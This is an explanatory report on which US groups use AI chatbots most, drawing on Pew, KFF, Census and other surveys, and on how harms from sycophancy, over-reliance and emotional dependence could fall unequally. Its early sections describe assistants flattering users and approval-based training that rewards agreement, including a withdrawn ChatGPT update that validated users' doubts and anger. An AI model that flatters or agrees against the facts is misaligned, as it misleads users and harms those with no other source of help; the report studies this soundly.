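# Who relies most on AI assistants and who bears their behavioural harms

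## What the harms are and how an unequal burden is measured

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a program that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known general ones. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to give useful replies. People use the same assistant for very different purposes, and one person might use it both to draft a letter and to talk about a divorce.

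Behavioural harm comes from how an assistant treats its user over ordinary use, with no ill will on anyone's side. This differs from misuse, such as a criminal getting hacking instructions out of an assistant. It is hard to tell whether behavioural harm falls more heavily on some people (the young, the poor, members of an ethnic minority, those without a doctor), partly because heavy use and serious harm are easy to confuse.

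### Sycophancy, over-reliance and emotional dependence

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the situation warrant. For example, a man tells a chatbot that he skipped his sister's wedding because the drive was long, and it assures him he was right to look after himself. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, call this social sycophancy because the reply affirms the person rather than a factual claim. An assistant can also be socially sycophantic by disagreeing with the user. If a user writes that they think they did something wrong, the assistant can flatter them by saying they didn't.

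Researchers use "sycophancy" loosely, to cover different behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open capitulation on matters of fact or logic, where a model abandons a right answer for the user's wrong one. Only 11 dealt with open endorsement of the user's emotions. Google's Gemini ranked most sycophantic on one standard test and least on another, because the first measures giving in to factual pushback and the second measures validation in personal advice. The distinction matters when comparing groups, because a student checking a sum and a widow writing about her grief are open to different kinds of flattery, and a good score on the first kind is weak evidence about the second.

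Over-reliance means accepting or depending on an assistant's output when one's own judgement, practice or another source would serve better. For example, a parent might describe a child's rash to an assistant, read that it is probably harmless, and not call the doctor who would have recognised it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour and trust as a state of mind. A person can trust an assistant and still check its answer, or doubt it and copy the answer anyway because time is short. The paper also distinguishes a single lapse from a long habit of letting a system do one's thinking, which can erode skill, and the broad definition above covers both.

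Whether another source "would serve better" also depends on whether the person has another source. The same parent with no doctor to ring may be acting sensibly, though a wrong answer will then harm the child more.

Emotional dependence means needing an assistant for comfort or company to the point of distress without it or withdrawal from people. An example is a student who talks to a chatbot every night, panics when the service goes down and has stopped answering friends' messages. Taking comfort from a chatbot does not by itself count as dependence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes a similar distinction between healthy engagement and exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, a 2026 paper on young adults, reports signs of emotional dependence in general-purpose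 use as well as in apps sold as companions, including unease when the chatbot is unavailable.

Signs of dependence are much more common than actual harm. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, read 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They found behaviours they associate with emotional over-reliance in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5%, so counting those behaviours as harm would overstate it about sixfold.

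### How training on approval produces agreement

After a model has learned from text, developers commonly train it on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to build a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely raters are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more common. If raters slightly favour answers that endorse what the user already believes, perhaps because those feel kinder, the reward model learns that preference and the final step amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for an idealised case in which training multiplies each answer's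 probability by e^(βr), where r is the score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. In a hypothetical example, a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, agreeing answers score one point higher than correcting ones, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model then agrees 54% of the time.

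Reward models do not necessarily favour agreement on every question. Shapira and colleagues ran publicly available reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer, and agreeing with the user got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On the rest, pushing harder towards high scores made the answers more truthful. Whether approval training produces sycophancy therefore depends on the raters' preferences on the question at hand. Still, 88.7% of the 106 experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed agreed that learning from human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy.

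The approval can come from ordinary users as well as paid raters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that, among other changes, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signal. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The small number of people who tried it before release had seemed to like it, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after launch. Users who click these buttons are grading the answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worst in this situation, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to reward agreement with it.

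### Four meanings of relying most

Relying most on AI assistants can mean that more of a group's members have ever used one, use one often, bring it serious personal matters, or have no other source of help. Which group relies most may depend on the definition.

*Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. Asian adults were one and a half times as likely as White adults to use chatbots at all, but more than twice as likely to use them daily. Black and White adults were close on any use, at 49% and 46%, yet 15% of Black adults used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 7% of White adults. Asian adults were far ahead of Black adults in daily use, but only two points ahead in use for emotional support or advice, a gap that may be only sampling error.

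Surveys need to ask separately whether people have an alternative to AI, because comparing usage across income groups can miss this. About three in ten American adults use AI for health information at least monthly, and KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found little variation by income. But when KFF asked people why they used AI for health advice, one in five said difficulty affording care was a major reason, rising to 32% among those with incomes below $40,000. Even this is a loose measure of having no alternative. According to West Health, a non-profit organisation, 84% of recent AI health users had still seen a healthcare provider. People with no alternative are a minority of users, so an average across all users will hide them.

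### Exposure, susceptibility and severity

Public-health researchers have long faced the same confusion between who is exposed to a hazard and who is harmed by it. One widely cited answer is the model of Finn Diderichsen and colleagues, which traces unequal health to unequal exposure, vulnerability and consequences. *Who is worthy of protection?* (Gauffin, 2026) reviews the model's application to COVID-19. The pandemic shows why these factors need separating, because the people infected first were not those who went on to bear most of the burden. In Sweden, news reports attributed high early infection rates among the middle class partly to people returning from the Alps. Income gaps in severe illness were fairly small in the first wave, then widened considerably in the second.

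For assistants, the same idea makes a product of three terms:

burden per head = share of the group exposed × chance of harm per exposed person × severity of the harm

Exposure is how much a group uses assistants and for what purposes. The simplest measure is the share of the group who use one for a given purpose. Susceptibility is how likely a given amount of exposure is to harm a person. Severity is how bad the harm is, which depends partly on what other help the person has. For example, two people might follow the same bad advice to stop a medicine, but one sees a nurse the following week who catches the mistake, while the other sees nobody. *Intersectional inequalities in COVID-19 hospitalisation and mortality* similarly lists the capacity to soften a bad outcome separately from exposure and susceptibility.

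Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each (all numbers here are invented). In A, 20% use a chatbot for emotional support, and in B 10% do. If 5% of those users come to harm in each group, 10 people are harmed in A and 5 in B. The risk per user is the same in both groups, but the burden per head is twice as high in A.

| Invented case | Users per 1,000 people | Chance of harm per user | People who come to harm | Severity (A = 1) | Burden per 1,000 people |
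|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 5% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Group B, equally susceptible | 100 | 5% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Group B, twice as susceptible | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Group B, twice as susceptible and with less other help | 100 | 10% | 10 | 2 | 20 |

If B's members are twice as susceptible, the gap in burden disappears, though each user in B faces double the risk. If they also have less help available, so that each harm is twice as bad, B bears the heavier burden despite having half as many users. A person deciding whether to confide in a chatbot needs to know the risk per user, while a health service deciding where to send counsellors needs to know the burden per head.

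The middle term has to be the chance of harm among the people who actually use the assistant, and they are not a random sample of the group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are very lonely and would face a 20% chance of harm from using a chatbot for support, while the other 900 would face a 2% chance. An experiment on a random sample of the group would put the average chance at 3.8%. But if 200 people use the chatbot, including all 100 of the lonely ones, the chance among users is 11%, and 22 people are harmed instead of the roughly 8 that the experiment would have predicted.

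The product also leaves out benefits. Nguyen and colleagues note that some users credit companion apps with easing their loneliness. A group could bear the most harm and still benefit overall.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

Surveys are good at measuring exposure. With a representative sample, a pollster can estimate what share of a group uses chatbots, how often and for what. Respondents can also report distress, but a single survey can't establish whether using chatbots made people lonelier or whether they were already lonely when they started.

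Tests of models involve no users. Researchers send fixed prompts and score the replies to estimate, for example, how much sycophancy an exposed person is likely to encounter. The amount affects the chance of harm but doesn't determine it, since people may disregard the flattery. To find out whether they do, researchers need experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant. These experiments provide the most direct evidence on susceptibility, and researchers can use them to look for moderators, personal traits that change the size of the effect. Cheng and colleagues found none in two experiments with 1,604 participants. Experiments are poor at measuring severity, though, because researchers avoid upsetting participants. In their live experiment, Cheng and colleagues deliberately kept to fairly low-stakes quarrels for this reason.

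Lawsuits, clinical files and other records of real cases show how severe the harms can be, but not how common they are. A court file can describe one teenager's attachment to a chatbot in detail, but it doesn't show how many others used the same product without harm. Calculating a rate requires the total number of users, which company logs provide. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment, but warned that such rare events are hard to detect and that its system flags some conversations wrongly. It gave no breakdown by age, income or ethnicity, and conversation logs contain little information about what other help a user has.

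One study could in principle measure all three terms if it followed a representative sample, observed their conversations, and recorded what happened to each person and who else they could turn to. But it would need a much larger sample than Pew's. About half of Pew's respondents use chatbots, so if OpenAI's rate held for chatbot users in general, a survey of that size would include roughly four people with signs of heightened attachment, far too few to break down by income or age.

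## Surveys of adults: who uses chatbots, and how often

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 24% use one daily, including 4% who do so "almost constantly". The figures come from a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, which invited 5,854 members of its standing panel of US adults. Of these, 5,119 answered, nearly all online. Since 2018, Pew has recruited panel members by mailing letters to randomly chosen addresses.

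The survey's 87% response rate counts only people who were already active members of Pew's panel. Only 12% of the people Pew first approached answered the recruitment survey, about three-quarters of those agreed to join the panel, and 40% of the joiners were still active by February. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall response rate of about 3%. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the country on age, education, ethnicity and several other traits, including how often people use the internet. Weighting on internet use matters because an online panel could easily attract people who also like chatbots. Weighting can't correct for traits that Pew doesn't weight on, such as willingness to try new software.

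### Age and ethnicity

The table gives Pew's results by group. The "daily users as a share of users" column is a calculation from the two before it.

| Group | Ever use a chatbot | Use one daily | Daily users as a share of users | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 24% | 49% | ±1.6 |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 47% | ±4.3 |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 56% | ±2.6 |
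| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 45% | ±2.9 |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 30% | ±3.0 |
| White | 46% | 20% | 43% | ±1.9 |
| Hispanic | 49% | 26% | 53% | ±4.4 |
| Black | 49% | 24% | 49% | ±4.9 |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 70% | 47% | 67% | ±5.6 |

Two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with less than a quarter of those aged 65 and over. That is a nearly threefold difference, and it rises to more than fourfold for daily use because older people who use chatbots tend to use them less often.

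Daily use is about the same among adults aged 30 to 49 as among those under 30, with a three-point difference that is within sampling error. According to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), the share of 30- to 49-year-olds using chatbots rose from 41% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while the share of under-30s rose from 55% to 66%. These rises are approximate because Pew changed the question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever do. The new wording is probably stricter, since someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up might answer yes only to the old question.

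Among Asian adults, 47% use chatbots daily, compared with 20% to 26% of White, Black and Hispanic adults. Pew interviewed only in English and Spanish, so its sample leaves out Asian adults who speak neither. Hispanic adults are somewhat more likely than White adults to use a chatbot daily, but the four-point gap between Black and White adults could be due to chance.

Pew Research Center notes that Asian Americans' higher chatbot use persists after accounting for gender, age, income and education. Asian Americans are more likely than other Americans to have degrees and high incomes, which are both associated with chatbot use, but these traits don't fully explain the gap. In effect, an Asian woman is still more likely to use chatbots than a White woman of the same age, education and income.

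Pew doesn't report the size of the remaining gap, but an analysis of Census Bureau data gives a rough idea. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* (Ford and Ford, 2026) found that Asian respondents were 21 points more likely than White respondents to report AI use in their household. The gap fell to 10 points after adjustment for age, income, education, sex, remote working and living in a metropolitan area, so these traits account for about half of it. The other half could come from differences in occupation, or from having friends and relatives who already use AI, but neither survey can show whether it does.

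### Income and education

Gottfried and colleagues found that chatbot use rises with family income, from 41% in the lower tier to 49% in the middle and 66% in the upper. They adjusted incomes for household size and local prices. For a family of three, the lower tier ends at about $51,900 and the upper tier starts at about $155,600. Gottfried and colleagues don't break down daily use by income or report chatbot use by education.

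The best recent source on AI use by education is the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, which surveyed 1,090 adults in November 2025. Half of those with a high-school education or less used AI for personal activities at least occasionally, compared with 60% of those with some college and 78% of those with a bachelor's degree or more. The gap between the least and most educated groups was larger at work, at 38% compared with 74%. In a Federal Reserve survey from October 2025, people with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely as those with a high-school diploma to use generative AI on the job, an even larger difference than NORC found (The Washington Times, 2026).

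It isn't clear whether the education gap is closing. In NORC's surveys, the gap in personal use between the least and most educated groups was 20 points in April 2025, 17 in August and 28 in November. Each survey had only 1,100 to 1,250 respondents, split into three education groups, so the gap could change by several points by chance.

In June 2025, the US Census Bureau surveyed a sample of about 30,000 households and asked about AI use (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 57% of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. The share rose with income, from 40.2% in households with incomes under $25,000 to 76.7% in those with $150,000 or more. It also rose with education, from 29.6% among people who hadn't finished high school to 74.9% among those with a bachelor's degree.

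Income and education overlap heavily, since graduates earn more. Ford and Ford tried to separate their effects using 7,209 responses to the Census survey. The richest households were 37 percentage points more likely than the poorest to use AI, but adjusting for education, age and the other traits cut this gap to 21 points. Most of the remaining income effect appeared at around $50,000, and AI use in households between $25,000 and $50,000 was statistically indistinguishable from use in those below $25,000. People with graduate degrees were 26 points more likely to report AI use than otherwise similar people with no college education.

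Ford and Ford then looked only at households that used AI and counted how many of seven purposes they used it for, such as finding facts or helping with schoolwork. Income made little difference except in the top bracket. Education and age mattered more. Respondents with graduate degrees reported about a quarter more purposes than those with no college education, and respondents over 60 reported about 42% fewer than those under 30. (Ford and Ford give 54% for the age gap, but they read a coefficient on a logarithmic scale directly as a percentage.) Poorer households are less likely to use AI at all, but those that use it do so for nearly as many purposes as richer households with similar education. The number of purposes doesn't measure time spent, since someone could use a chatbot for hours for a single purpose.

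### Why household use differs from personal use

The Census figures measure something different from Pew's, because a Census respondent counts as a user if anyone in the household used AI. Larger households therefore have more chances to count. Suppose every adult has an independent 40% chance of using AI, whatever their income. Then 40% of people living alone would report use, compared with 64% of couples, since the chance that neither partner uses AI is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If all poor households had one adult and all rich ones had two, the survey would show a 24-point income gap even though individual use didn't vary with income.

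In real households, partners tend to have similar habits, which weakens this effect. But household income rises with the number of earners, and Ford and Ford didn't adjust for household size, so the effect may explain some of the Census gradient. Pew's figures avoid this problem because Pew asked about respondents' own use and adjusted income for household size. Its 25-point gap between the upper and lower income tiers is therefore better evidence that richer people personally use chatbots more.

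Counting households may also explain why USAFacts reports the highest use among 40- to 54-year-olds, at 65.2%, slightly ahead of 25- to 39-year-olds. Too few people under 25 responded for a reliable figure. Many people in their forties live with teenagers, and 11.7% of all respondents said that somebody in their household had used AI for school projects. A mother who has never used ChatGPT would count as living in an AI-using household if she knows her son uses it for homework.

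The Census question also covered more than chatbots. About a fifth of respondents reported AI built into another product they used. Its two-month window also doesn't distinguish households that tried AI once from those that use it every day.

The surveys also give conflicting results by ethnicity. In the Census data, as reported by USAFacts, Black (46.6%) and Hispanic (50.3%) respondents were less likely than White respondents (57.3%) to report household use. Pew found slightly higher personal use among Black and Hispanic adults than among White adults, and NORC found personal AI use at 69% among Hispanic adults and 58% among White adults. Household size is unlikely to explain the conflict, because Hispanic households tend to be larger, which should raise their Census figure. After adjustment, Ford and Ford found no significant difference between White respondents and either group. General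 use among Black and Hispanic adults is probably not far from the national average.

### Why other headline figures disagree

Even surveys of personal use give very different levels. In a May 2026 Elon University survey of 1,505 adults, 65% had used a large language model in the past week (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Three months earlier, Pew had found that only 49% ever used a chatbot. Growth can't plausibly explain the whole difference. One possible reason is that some people count reading the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results as using Google's Gemini. In Elon's survey, 38% said they had used Gemini in the past week, while in Pew's, 24% said they ever used it. Gottfried and colleagues found that more adults read such summaries (60%) than use chatbots.

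Estimates of frequent use vary even more. Yafah Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* reports polls by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. The share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026, a third of Pew's figure for daily use in February, to 19% by August. People may report more frequent use when describing their usual habits than when counting days in a particular week. Epoch AI says in *Polling on AI usage* (2026) that its October poll replaced "past week" with "past 7 days" and made "5 or more days" the top answer, and that such changes may alter what people report.

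Questions about work have the same problem. Pew found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. A month later, the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) put AI use on the job at 55%, after asking workers about 11 specific tasks. A list of tasks can remind people of uses they would otherwise forget, and the Census question wasn't limited to chatbots.

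It is therefore risky to compare groups using figures from different surveys. Comparisons within a survey are safer, since everybody answered the same question. The gradients by age, income and education appear in several surveys that asked quite different questions, so the wording of any one question is unlikely to have produced them.

### Which assistants richer and poorer people use

Richer and poorer people also tend to use different products. Epoch AI pooled three polls from March and April 2026, covering about 5,000 adults, and looked at the household incomes of each assistant's weekly users.

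| | Household income under $50,000 | Household income $100,000 or more | Weekly users in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 24% | 50% | – |
| Claude | 6% | 80% | 201 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15% | 64% | 590 |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 60% | 1,611 |
| Google Gemini | 20% | 56% | 1,105 |
| Meta AI | 32% | 37% | 359 |
| Character.AI | 47% | 33% | 39 |

These figures imply that adults in households earning $100,000 or more are about 1.7 times as likely as those in households earning under $50,000 to use ChatGPT weekly, and about six times as likely to use Claude. But they are only about half as likely to use Meta AI. Meta has built its assistant into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so many people come across it without looking for a chatbot.

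The companion app Character.AI has the poorest users of all the chatbots, but this finding is based on only 39 people, and the share from households with incomes under $25,000 could be from about 15% to 39%. In Pew's survey, 7% of adults under 30 used it, compared with 1% of those over 50, so its users' low incomes may partly reflect their age.

The overall relationship between income and chatbot use is therefore an unreliable guide to who uses any particular chatbot. If one company's assistant is more sycophantic than another's, the mix of rich and poor people exposed to the extra flattery will depend on which company makes it.

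### Evidence from other countries

The studies from outside the United States that Ford and Ford review support the age gradient better than the income gradient. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 100,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI and found in 2024 that younger workers and men were the first to take up ChatGPT. Employers' restrictions and a need for training were the main barriers for those who didn't use it. Telling workers more about what AI could do changed their beliefs but barely changed their use. Since the sample covered only people in exposed jobs, it provides little evidence about Danes who are retired, unemployed or in manual work.

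The closest evidence for Britain is a 2025 study by Bassignana, Curry and Hovy, who surveyed 1,000 American and British adults and collected 6,482 requests the participants had made to chatbots. People of higher socioeconomic status used chatbots more often, and more for writing, coding and data analysis, while people of lower status used them more for entertainment and general knowledge. The results fit the American income gradient, but the study combines the two countries and isn't a national estimate for either.

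The evidence on poorer countries comes from web traffic. Liu and Wang tracked visits to the 40 most popular generative AI tools across more than 200 economies. As of early 2024, low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of the world's ChatGPT traffic, far below their share of the world's population. Users across the whole sample tended to be young, highly educated and male. Traffic data can't show whether a country's richer citizens make most of its visits. The data are also nearly three years old, a long time given how quickly use has grown in the United States.

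### The view that poorer people mainly miss out

Many people see these gradients as a new digital divide, in which heavy general use is mainly among younger, richer and more educated people and the main danger for the poor is missing out on the benefits. Some evidence suggests the benefits are real. Pew found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought chatbots hurt it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, cited by Ford and Ford, followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 15% on average, with the largest gains among less experienced and less skilled workers. If this holds in other jobs, the people least likely to use AI may gain the most from it.

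The view also implies that behavioural harm falls mostly on the well-off, because more of them use chatbots.

The surveys support the claim that heavy chatbot users are mainly richer people fairly well, but it is partly an inference, because Pew's income figures cover any use. Epoch AI's weekly figures and the British and American study also suggest this. There are many exceptions, though, since about one in six of ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States lives in a household with an income under $50,000.

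It's less clear that poor people lack access. The main chatbots have free versions, and most non-users give other reasons for not using them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of non-users cited lack of interest as a major reason, 54% cited privacy and 45% cited distrust of the answers' accuracy. Only 29% cited not knowing how to use chatbots. Ford and Ford conclude that the divide comes from differences in skills and education, which cheaper devices or faster broadband wouldn't fix. About a third of the non-users they studied had opted out of AI, and income and education barely predicted who had. But they may understate the role of income, because low income can limit education, and adjusting for education removes that part of its effect.

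Ford and Ford also doubt that closing the gap would always be good. A skilled worker who drafts reports faster with AI gains from using it more, but a student who has it do their homework may learn less. A programme that just persuaded more people to use chatbots would increase both kinds of use.

The implication about harm is the weakest part of the view because it assumes that all users face the same risk, and these surveys didn't measure risk.

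### Minutes, harm and people outside the panels

None of these surveys measured how long people spend with chatbots. Someone who asks for a recipe each evening and someone who talks to a chatbot from dinner until midnight could both tell Pew that they use one "about once a day". Pew's "almost constantly" category probably includes some of the heaviest users, but who chooses it depends on how people interpret the phrase. Epoch AI's newer question puts people who use AI at the office on five weekdays in the same category as people who use it all day, every day.

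Survey answers about whether people feel harmed are hard to interpret. In the Elon survey, Rainie and Anderson found that 39% of users felt they were growing too dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Yet only 8% said AI had worsened their critical thinking, and 42% said it had improved. So at least 31% of users felt they were growing too dependent but didn't report that their critical thinking had worsened. They may be right, or they may not have noticed the damage, and finding out which would require testing how well they think.

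Data on trust also leave it unclear whether graduates are more prone to over-reliance. NORC found that 61% of people with a bachelor's degree had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 41% of those with a high-school education or less. But the survey included people who never used AI, and only 20% of them trusted it, compared with 80% of daily users. The whole difference could therefore arise because more graduates use AI.

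Some people had no chance of being surveyed. Pew's survey covers only adults living outside institutions, which excludes prisoners and nursing-home residents, and teenagers need separate surveys. Pew's postal recruitment list covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and people without a fixed address are especially likely to be missing. Someone who sleeps in a shelter and has a phone but no doctor might rely on a chatbot more than almost anyone in the panel.

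## Surveys of adults who turn to chatbots for health, comfort or company

General chatbot use rises with income and education, but use for comfort or company is especially common among younger adults, ethnic minorities and people without health insurance.

### Emotional support and companionship

In its February 2026 survey, Pew also asked people what they used chatbots for. The ethnic breakdown below comes from the same Pew analysis as the figures on daily use, the age breakdown from Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), and the totals from Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The last column is the first column divided by the share of the group who ever use a chatbot.

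| Group | Emotional support or advice | Companionship | Medical advice | Emotional support, as a share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 10% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| White | 7% | 2% | 18% | 15% |
| Hispanic | 13% | 7% | 23% | 27% |
| Black | 15% | 5% | 21% | 31% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 17% | 9% | 39% | 24% |
| Ages 18–29 | 20% | 7% | 27% | 30% |
| Ages 30–49 | 13% | 6% | 25% | 21% |
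| Ages 50–64 | 4% | 2% | 17% | 10% |
| Ages 65 and over | 2% | 1% | 11% | 9% |

Black and White adults use chatbots at nearly the same rate, so the gap in how many turn to them for emotional support comes almost entirely from what users do with chatbots. Asian adults are more likely than White adults to use chatbots for emotional support, partly because a much larger share of Asian adults use chatbots at all. The differences among Black, Hispanic and Asian adults in this use could be due to chance, but each group's gap with White adults is too large to be chance.

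Age makes an even bigger difference. Adults under 30 are about three times as likely as those aged 65 and over to use a chatbot, but ten times as likely to use one for emotional support. People aged 30 to 49 have caught up with the under-30s in daily use, but the share who use chatbots for emotional support is still seven percentage points lower.

Black and Hispanic adults are younger on average than White adults, which must explain some of the ethnic gap in using chatbots for emotional support, but can't explain all of it. If only age mattered, about nine in ten Black adults would have to be under 50 for their overall rate to reach 15%. Pew adjusted for age, income and other traits only for the differences it discusses in its text. Emotional support appears only in its chart, so the size of the adjusted gap is unknown. Pew also hasn't broken down emotional support by income.

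### Elon University's companion users

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey on the emotional and social uses of chatbots. The pollster YouGov interviewed 4,268 internet users from opt-in online panels and kept 4,031 to match the adult population on gender, age, race and education. The 1,000 who had used a chatbot for an emotional or social purpose in the past six months answered the full questionnaire. After weighting, they represent 27% of internet-using adults.

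This figure is much higher than Pew's because the definition is broad. According to a summary by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, also titled *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), any one of seven purposes was enough: amusement, sharing experiences, personal advice, company when lonely, discussing feelings, role-play or romantic chat. Someone who had used a chatbot once for amusement would therefore count. Two-thirds of these companion users had used a chatbot for amusement, compared with 32% for discussing feelings and 20% for company when lonely.

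The two surveys give similar estimates for the narrower purposes. Twenty per cent of 27% is about 5% of internet-using adults, close to the 4% who told Pew that they used chatbots for companionship. The same calculation for discussing feelings gives 9%, compared with Pew's 10% for emotional support.

Companion use is about equally common among adults aged 18 to 29 (36%) and 30 to 49 (38%), but falls to 17% among those aged 50 to 64 and 14% among those 65 and older. It is more common among people with some college (31%) or a four-year degree (29%) than among postgraduates (25%) or people with a high-school education or less (24%). The rate is 32% among Hispanic adults, 31% among Black adults and 26% among White adults.

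A Washington Post story carried by Newsday described use as "roughly similar across race, gender or education level". This is a reasonable summary of the broad measure. If the sample had the country's ethnic mix, the margin of error on each gap with White adults is about five points, so the Black–White gap could be chance and the Hispanic–White gap is only slightly larger than the margin. But much of the broad measure is use for amusement, which hides a larger difference between groups. The next table shows each group's rate of companion use multiplied by the share of its companion users who named each purpose.

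| Purpose in the past six months | White internet users | Black internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the seven | 26% | 31% |
| Amusement | 18% | 20% |
| Personal advice | 10% | 13% |
| Discussing feelings | 8% | 10% |
| Company when lonely | 4% | 9% |

Black and White adults use chatbots for amusement at nearly the same rate, but Black adults are about twice as likely as White adults to use one when lonely. The loneliness figure is imprecise because only about 140 of the companion users were Black, though Pew found a similar ratio for companionship.

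The Elon figures are hard to reconcile with Pew's for Asian adults. Rainie and Husser group Asian adults with several smaller populations as "other", and only 18% of this group were companion users. Yet 35% of Asian adults told Pew that they used chatbots for fun or entertainment, which alone would make them companion users by Elon's definition. The volunteers in YouGov's panel may be unusual, or companion use may be lower among the other people in the category. Pew's figures are more reliable here because it recruited randomly and surveyed more Asian adults.

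Rainie and Husser don't give the incomes of the people they screened out, so their tables can't show whether poorer adults are more likely to become companion users. Among the 1,000 companion users they surveyed, poorer people used chatbots less often but were more likely to have used one when lonely. Of those with incomes under $50,000, 28% used a chatbot daily and 24% had used one when lonely, compared with 44% and 15% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. A survey that measured only frequency would therefore suggest that richer companion users rely most on chatbots.

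### What companion users report going wrong

Of the companion users in the survey, 35% said AI had at some point seemed to agree with them too much, 27% to want to keep them talking, and 15% to make them feel less in touch with reality. Fewer said it had seemed to make them feel lonely (7%) or discourage them from talking with other people (6%). Companion users who noticed excessive agreement make up about 9% of all internet-using adults, and those who felt less in touch with reality make up about 4%.

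These answers don't give a rate of harm. "Less in touch with reality" could describe a delusion or the daze after two hours of role-play, and because of the word "ever", a single odd evening counts the same as a lasting problem. Among companion users, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, while 16% said they often or sometimes felt worse.

Complaints that AI agrees too much are especially hard to interpret, because people have to notice flattery to report it, and those who notice it can discount it. Black companion users were less likely than White ones to make this complaint (25% compared with 37%). They may have received less flattery, noticed less of it or minded it less, and each explanation has a different implication for risk. Companion users under 45 were more likely to complain than older ones (40% compared with 23%), but they also used chatbots more.

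Questions about attachment come closer to measuring emotional dependence. About a quarter of companion users (24%) would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot". This share hardly varied with income and was almost the same among Black and White users, but it was 32% among those the survey classed as low in sociability and 19% among those high in sociability. The less sociable were also about twice as likely to find AI more reliable or supportive than friends or family (27% compared with 13%). Attachment seems more closely linked to isolation than to income or ethnicity, regardless of whether the isolation or the chatbot use came first.

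### Mental-health advice and insurance

In February and March 2026, KFF asked 1,343 adults whether they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. It found that 29% had done so for their physical health and 16% for their mental health. KFF reached 324 of the adults through randomly generated prepaid mobile numbers, partly to include more Black and Hispanic adults.

KFF found no differences by ethnicity or insurance in the share of adults who used chatbots for physical health. For mental health, 21% of Black adults, 19% of Hispanic adults and 12% of White adults used them. So did 30% of uninsured adults, compared with 14% of insured adults.

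KFF warns that these traits overlap, since younger adults and Hispanic adults are more likely to lack insurance. The rate among adults under 30 was 28%, so even a group made up entirely of young people would fall slightly short of the 30% for uninsured adults. But the poll can't have included many uninsured people, so their figure could easily be several points too high or too low.

KFF also asked people who had used AI for either kind of health advice why they did so. Most (65%) said a major reason was wanting a quick answer. One in five cited cost, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. This last reason was far more common among users under 30 (38%) than among those aged 50 and over (6%), and a quarter of users with incomes below $40,000 lacked a regular provider. KFF didn't publish the reasons for mental health use separately, so these results don't directly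 show that uninsured people turn to chatbots because they can't get therapy.

Among people who had used AI for physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other provider about it, but only 42% of those who had used it for mental health followed up with a mental-health professional. The mental-health users who did not follow up make up about 9% of all adults. Some of them did not need a professional because they were only reading about a condition.

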